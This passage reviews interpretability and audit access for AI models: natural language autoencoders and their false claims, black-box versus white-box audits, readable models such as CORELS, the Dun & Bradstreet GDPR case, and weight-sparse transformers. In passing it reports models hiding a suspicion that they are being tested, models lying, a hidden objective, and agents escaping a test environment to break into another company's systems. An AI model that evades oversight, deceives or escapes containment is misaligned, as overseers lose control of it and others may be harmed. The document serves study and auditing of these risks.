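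FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

Suppose always guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This arrangement resembles Treviso and Martins' explainer and layperson, and it carries the same risk of a private code. The objective does not require readable text, because nonsense earns the full reward if the reconstructor can decode it. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose.

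Two measures keep the text in English. Before the joint training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the joint training, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence discourages the verbaliser from drifting from its initial style. By the end, the FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

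The text also has to stay under 500 tokens. Many activations come from longer inputs, so the verbaliser can't solve the problem by copying out the entire input, although it sometimes quotes whole sentences.

One experiment tested whether the text is related to what the model does next. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The edit changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

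The texts can also suggest hypotheses that nobody would have thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the verbaliser's texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began. These mentions led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

### Hidden codes and false claims

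To look for private codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the verbaliser's texts, translated them into French and shuffled the order of the points. These changes preserve meaning but would disrupt a code that depended on particular words or positions. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. Cutting the texts to two or three sentences or rewriting them to remove contradictions lowered the FVE much more. Both of these changes remove information, so neither result is clear evidence of a code, though the second suggests that the reconstructor can use contradictory statements.

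The quality of the writing declined steadily during training. The texts also contained many false claims about the input, at a roughly constant rate throughout. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and give more weight to claims that appear at several neighbouring tokens.

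*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the input. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. "Unsupported" covers anything that the input neither states nor implies, so it could include correct remarks about the model's own processing. Other claims were invented. For example, one input gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the verbaliser produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

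The same texts were informative enough that a judge that saw only the text picked the true continuation of the input from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for three open models, the texts grew more informative as reconstruction improved, but unsupported claims and writing defects also increased. At Anthropic, the rate of false claims stayed flat. The results may differ because the two groups used different models and judges.

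Wrong names can help the reconstructor. "Scott Gellell" is false, but it indicates that the activation concerns a person's full name, with a surname that looks something like "Grizzell". A vaguer but true description might lead to a worse reconstruction.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) turns this into a general objection. It imagines a text stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second describes what the activation does. If the second clause doesn't affect the reconstruction, it can be deleted without making the reconstruction worse. If it does, its reward depends on whether it brings the reconstruction closer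 to the original, which a false clause could do equally well. Similarly, a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him and still be wrong about what he did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the truth of a claim affects reconstruction. Deleting single true claims from the texts harmed reconstruction more than deleting single false ones. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that we should expect this if the reconstructor relies on how close a claim is to the input, because true claims about the input are usually the closest. The deletions also tested only claims about the input, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

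Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related prediction on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The prediction was that the texts may be poor at ruling out rival accounts of the same activation, because training never requires them to. Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. It turned each candidate account into an activation, and the test selected the account whose activation was closest to the real one.

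The autoencoder's own text beat texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons. In harder comparisons, against copies of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it beat the altered copy only 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval, based on 35 conversations, is 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

On average, the reconstructed activation points about 22 degrees away from the true one. Making one claim in the explanation false, while keeping nearly the same words, increases that error by just 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true increases it by 1.78 degrees, and substituting a text about another conversation increases it by almost 24. The reconstructor is therefore more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim in nearly the same words.

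A private code doesn't seem to be responsible. When a model from outside the pair reworded the texts, the median loss was 2.1% of the distance to a text about another conversation. But for 5% of the rewrites, the loss was over a quarter of that distance, and these rewrites can't be identified from their wording.

The 60.2% is hard to interpret because the experiment assumes that the autoencoder's own text is true. In Lek and colleagues' tests of the released autoencoder for the same model, 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. If the edited claim was already false, both accounts are wrong about it, and there is no particular reason to expect the original to win. Some of the poor result may therefore come from false originals, which still make the texts unreliable but are a different fault from being unable to tell true accounts from false ones. Denamganaï also tested only claims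 that can be checked against the conversation, and leaves open whether the texts do better or worse on a model's plans and intentions.

Those are the claims auditors care about most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used autoencoders to look for cases where Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it. The autoencoders' written explanations referred to tests more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or adjusted the model's activations to weaken the idea of a test. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model follows these changes, but they question whether it is a belief about being tested, since a state that only registers artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would follow them too.

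Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the texts as hypotheses and checking them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks work for rhymes and faulty training data, but that independent evidence is missing for hidden goals and deception, where the tool would be most valuable. They propose that reports use separate fields for claims that identify an activation and claims about its role, and mark untested claims about its role as hypotheses. The reconstructor makes some tests easy to run. An auditor can edit a claim about the activation's role, see whether the reconstruction changes, and if it does, apply the difference to the model and observe its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a toy setting where Claude gave even numbers because its instructions rewarded them, although the user had asked for an odd one. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised"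 in the text, Claude gave odd numbers more often.

### Changing what the training rewards

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges faithfulness one claim at a time and requires each claim to be true of the activation and grounded in it. The reconstruction error is a single number for the whole text, so it can't show whether each claim meets this standard.

Lek and colleagues found another weakness in that number. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and always has length 1. The reconstructor must output one direction. If it outputs "right", its squared error is 0 when the answer is right, 4 when it is left, and 2 when it is up or down, which averages 2. If the verbaliser's text correctly describes the direction as horizontal, the squared error for "right" is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average is still 2, even though the text has ruled out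 half the possibilities.

Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor the text and a noisy version of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy version lies between right and up, the reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to choose right, so the verbaliser gets a reward for including it. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims and fewer defects in the writing. It still doesn't reward truth directly, because it also rewards false claims that help remove the noise.

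Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded truth directly. A language model read the input and some sampled continuations, then scored the verbaliser's claims against them. When they applied this reward throughout training, the texts became vague. For an announcement about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary verbaliser wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with this reward throughout wrote of a "likely university setting". When they applied the reward only in a short final phase, the claims became considerably more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

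Their improved autoencoder also reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a summary of the activations at earlier tokens. It beat the original method on most of their tests. Writing a text for every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, so another version can read the average activation over as many as 256 tokens. Averaging helped reveal that a model had made up a record, because traces of the fabrication appeared throughout the passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at a single token.

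Every score rose in the first 100 rounds of training, but two later fell even as reconstruction kept improving. One measured whether the texts mention a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had answered without written working. The other was about when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the verbaliser drops this information in favour of details that contribute more to the reconstruction.

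The texts can still reveal information missing from a model's answers. Qwen3-8B guessed a book's date of writing more accurately from texts about its own activations than from an excerpt of the book. The same was true of a blogger's age and an essay writer's native language.

Written explanations have done less well at predicting what the model will do on other inputs, which is what simulation accuracy measures. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations with claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change how often a model behaves in some way. One such claim is that renaming a function's parameters from max and min to a and b changes whether the model misstates the function's range. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Bazzani and Mossing report that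 several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not help in judging these claims beyond what the transcript alone provided.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. To find out which mistakes the wrong mark had caused, they removed it and ran the model again. A judge read the verbaliser's text and estimated whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the new methods raised them substantially. One possible reason is that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

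## What access to the whole model gives

Someone with a copy of a model can find out what it would have done with a different prompt by changing the prompt and running it again. This is a large part of the appeal of full transparency, meaning access to the architecture and weights. People also use "transparency" for two other things, and a model can have any one of the three without the others.

### Three meanings of transparency

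The simplest meaning of "transparent" is that a model has been published. Anyone can download BERT-base, for example, and look at all 110 million of its weights. The word can also mean that a model is simple enough for a person to follow, like the five-term score, or that somebody has worked out what its parts do and how they fit together, as engineers understand a jet engine too complicated to simulate in their heads.

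Secrecy and complexity are separate obstacles to understanding a model. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* uses "black box" for both models that are too complicated to understand and models that their owners keep secret. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could follow it if it were published. BERT-base is already public but is too complicated for people to follow.

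Lipton describes three kinds of transparency. Simulatability requires that a person can step through the model's whole calculation. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training well enough to prove things about it, for example that training always arrives at the same solution. Such proofs exist for linear models but not for modern deep learning.

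Anyone can calculate the five-term score, but it isn't decomposable for a reader who doesn't know what a to e stand for. Even a clearly labelled weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's three kinds of transparency to classify simple models. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee any of the three.

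### What outsiders can do with the weights

The best argument for full access is that investigators can experiment on the weights, even if the file itself is a trivial explanation. Whoever writes an explanation has to decide in advance what is relevant, whereas the weights and architecture leave out nothing that the model computes. Investigators can therefore return later with new questions or new tools, even years after the model has gone out of use, if the developer keeps a copy.

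*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of access an outside auditor might have. Black-box access lets auditors choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities or activations. White-box access gives auditors the weights, activations and gradients, and lets them train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model, including its training data, source code and the developer's test results.

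Auditors can find a failure by sending queries, but no finite number of queries can rule one out. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a small classifier on them to predict whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no such classifier works, the chatbot probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. If one does work, the activations contain the information, but the chatbot may not use it. White-box access also lets auditors use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, or train it briefly on harmful examples to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back.

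Outsiders can also test whether an explanation is faithful, but the access they need depends on the claim being tested. An auditor can check whether a review would have been classified as positive with "Hawaii" in place of "Iran" using only the classifier's labels for the two versions. Measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency requires the classifier's probabilities. The auditor needs the attention weights to confirm that a highlight marks the words with the most attention, and must be able to read or change an activation to test a claim about it.

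Even the simplest of these checks assumes that the developer answers queries honestly. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who sometimes replies with the model's response to a different input, and trained detectors to spot the substitution in small classifiers. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Detectors given only the classifier's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, however many queries they had. Those given the raw score behind each answer and the activations from three hidden layers averaged about 0.69. An auditor with the weights wouldn't need a detector, because they could run the query themselves and compare the results.

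That auditor would still have to know that the weights belong to the model the public uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because queries provide evidence about the specific system being examined. A company may also put filters around a model, and these aren't in the weights. Auditors therefore need to query the live system even when they have a copy of the model.

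Access to a model's internals doesn't always help much. In a second task, Goyal and colleagues had detectors estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries or a larger detector could reduce the error by up to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. The smaller gain from internals makes sense because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs.

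The third task was to detect when a large language model was lying. Without activations, detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts had an AUROC of 0.90. With activations from one layer, they reached 0.92 after 100 transcripts and 0.98 after 3,000. But these detectors were trained on transcripts from models instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lies, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most training data. In some cases, more access to the model made the detectors worse, possibly because they learned details peculiar to one kind of lie.

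Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query it did not. The first team may have relied on the training data as much as on the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that records of a model's development can reveal problems that are hard to find by testing, such as a developer's reliance on an unrepresentative group of people for training data.

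In practice, auditors often get far less access. OpenAI's agents once escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a proper audit of a leading developer as one based on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

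Developers resist such access partly because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they like on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could develop tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. They could also work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. This would give them most of the benefits of full access without the developer publishing anything.

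### Models simple enough to read

Rudin would rather avoid the problem by using a simple model from the start. Her main example is a rival to COMPAS that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
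3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A defendant can see that being male counts against an 18-year-old, and object. A judge can see that the list ignores how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that it does.

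Fewer inputs also mean fewer data-entry mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in a COMPAS form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For the three facts in the rule list, it is about 3%.

The dispute over whether COMPAS is racially biased shows what is lost when a model's formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race, other than through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Researchers could settle this with the formula, but not with an approximation of it.

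CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule is added only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The formula therefore specifies how much accuracy can be given up for readability. Rudin argues that readable models often lose almost no accuracy and can even end up more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came when people interpreted the results, found problems in the data and corrected them.

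This argument is strongest for structured data, where each column already means something, such as age or number of offences. Images and text don't come in such columns. What the word "poorly" implies in a film review, for example, depends on the words around it. Nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a novel or hold a conversation. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, although she thinks some interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy.

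Readable models also take more expertise and computing time to develop, and a company may find it hard to charge for a rule list that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Neither proposal would rule out a black box that is more accurate than every readable model. Lipton warns against giving up that accuracy too readily, because a transparent model that doctors trust might still improve patients' health less than the black box would.

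### What people do with visible coefficients

Even a model that people can follow may mislead them. In the apartment experiments, seeing the coefficients could make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose some apartments that their model was bound to get wrong. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One test apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom, so the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the predicted price.

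In the first experiment, participants had a model with either two or eight features, and either saw its coefficients or didn't. A fifth group had no model. For this apartment, all four groups with a model gave higher prices than the group without one. Whether seeing the coefficients made things worse varied across the four experiments:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Were people worse at correcting the model when they saw its coefficients? |
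|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

Judging from the test statistics, the gap was roughly a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second and fourth. The harm was therefore modest and preventable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. They studied only members of the public using one kind of model for one task, so specialists might do better.

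Seeing the coefficients didn't bring the expected benefit on ordinary apartments either. For these apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions than by adjusting them, but those who saw a two-feature model's coefficients followed it no more closely than those who had an eight-feature black box.

The researchers did benefit from the coefficients. They could see that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartments that misled the participants. They had time to look for weaknesses in the model, while the participants had to price one apartment after another.

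### A formula is not enough under European law

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also sent her information indicating that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

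A court in Vienna appointed an expert to decide what information the company had to give CK. This included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data led to the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the information.

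The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Merely handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that, for a credit score, it could be enough to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result.

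This reasoning is about what the recipient can understand, so a formula as short as the five-term score might be acceptable. The suggested alternative is a counterfactual explanation, which Rudin considers inadequate for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the judges found that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

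The ruling allows an authority to see the formula while the person affected gets a readable explanation. But it requires this disclosure only when the company claims that some of the information is protected. Authorities can demand information in other cases too, but the judgment doesn't oblige them to check every explanation. CK's case shows why checking matters, since what the company told her didn't match the assessment that lost her the contract. The judges said the company would have to explain any such difference.

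### Making the weights readable

Access to the weights would be more useful if people could understand them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make this easier by training small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few other parts of the network. In an ordinary dense model, almost every weight is nonzero, and a single neuron may contribute to many unrelated calculations.

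To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on that task. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit chooses the right quotation mark to end a piece of text in Python, which must match the mark that began it. It works in three steps:

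1. An early layer produces two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number from it.
3. The sign of the copied number determines which mark the model writes.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections in total, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

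Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict mistakes they had not yet seen. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and that extra opening brackets in an earlier comment would make it use too many. Both predictions were right, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Studying the weights therefore did help people predict a model's behavior, which human studies had not shown for highlights, but the researchers spent about a day on each circuit.

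Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. It may be possible to avoid this problem by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with connections called bridges that translate between their activations. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other type.

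A circuit explains how a model does one task, but the same weight may do something else in another task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for descriptions of single weights that hold across all kinds of text. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this undid.

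Suppose removing a weight raises the model's prediction error by 0.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.009, those other places account for 10%. A rule passes if the first figure is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

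The strictest version of the test required rules to work reliably on ten fresh samples of text. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15.0% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 9.6% in a sparse model trained on children's stories, 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture, and 0.4% in another dense model, Pythia-70m. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable short description. Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

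Other researchers make models interpretable at a coarser level. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists sparsity and alignment with human concepts among five design principles. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs that traces any group of words it generates to parts of the prompt, human-understandable concepts and training data. It is competitive with open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The researchers also found that interpretability improved as their models grew.

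Sparse models may therefore need enormous amounts of compute because they make individual weights readable, not because interpretability in general requires it. But a list of concepts is again a summary that leaves out most of the calculation, so someone still needs access to the model to check it.

### Whether access and explanations compete

CK needed to know why the company had refused her and what she could dispute. The formula alone would have told her little, but she also had no way to check a readable explanation. If the company says that a different address would have given her a passing score, an authority can test this by rerunning the assessment with that address. If the company says that her sex played no part, a single run can't settle it, and the authority would need the formula or many queries.

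A readable explanation shows the person affected what they can accept or dispute, while access to the whole model lets someone else check whether that explanation is true. For a model like the three-rule list, the same few lines can serve both purposes.

Readable explanations and full access to the model compete when one replaces the other. A company might publish its weights and claim to have explained its decisions, or offer highlights to avoid admitting auditors. The two can also compete for a reader's attention, as when people looked at coefficients and overlooked the third bathroom. Limiting explanations to readable forms makes sense for someone in CK's position, but there is no reason to apply the same limit to what an auditor may see.
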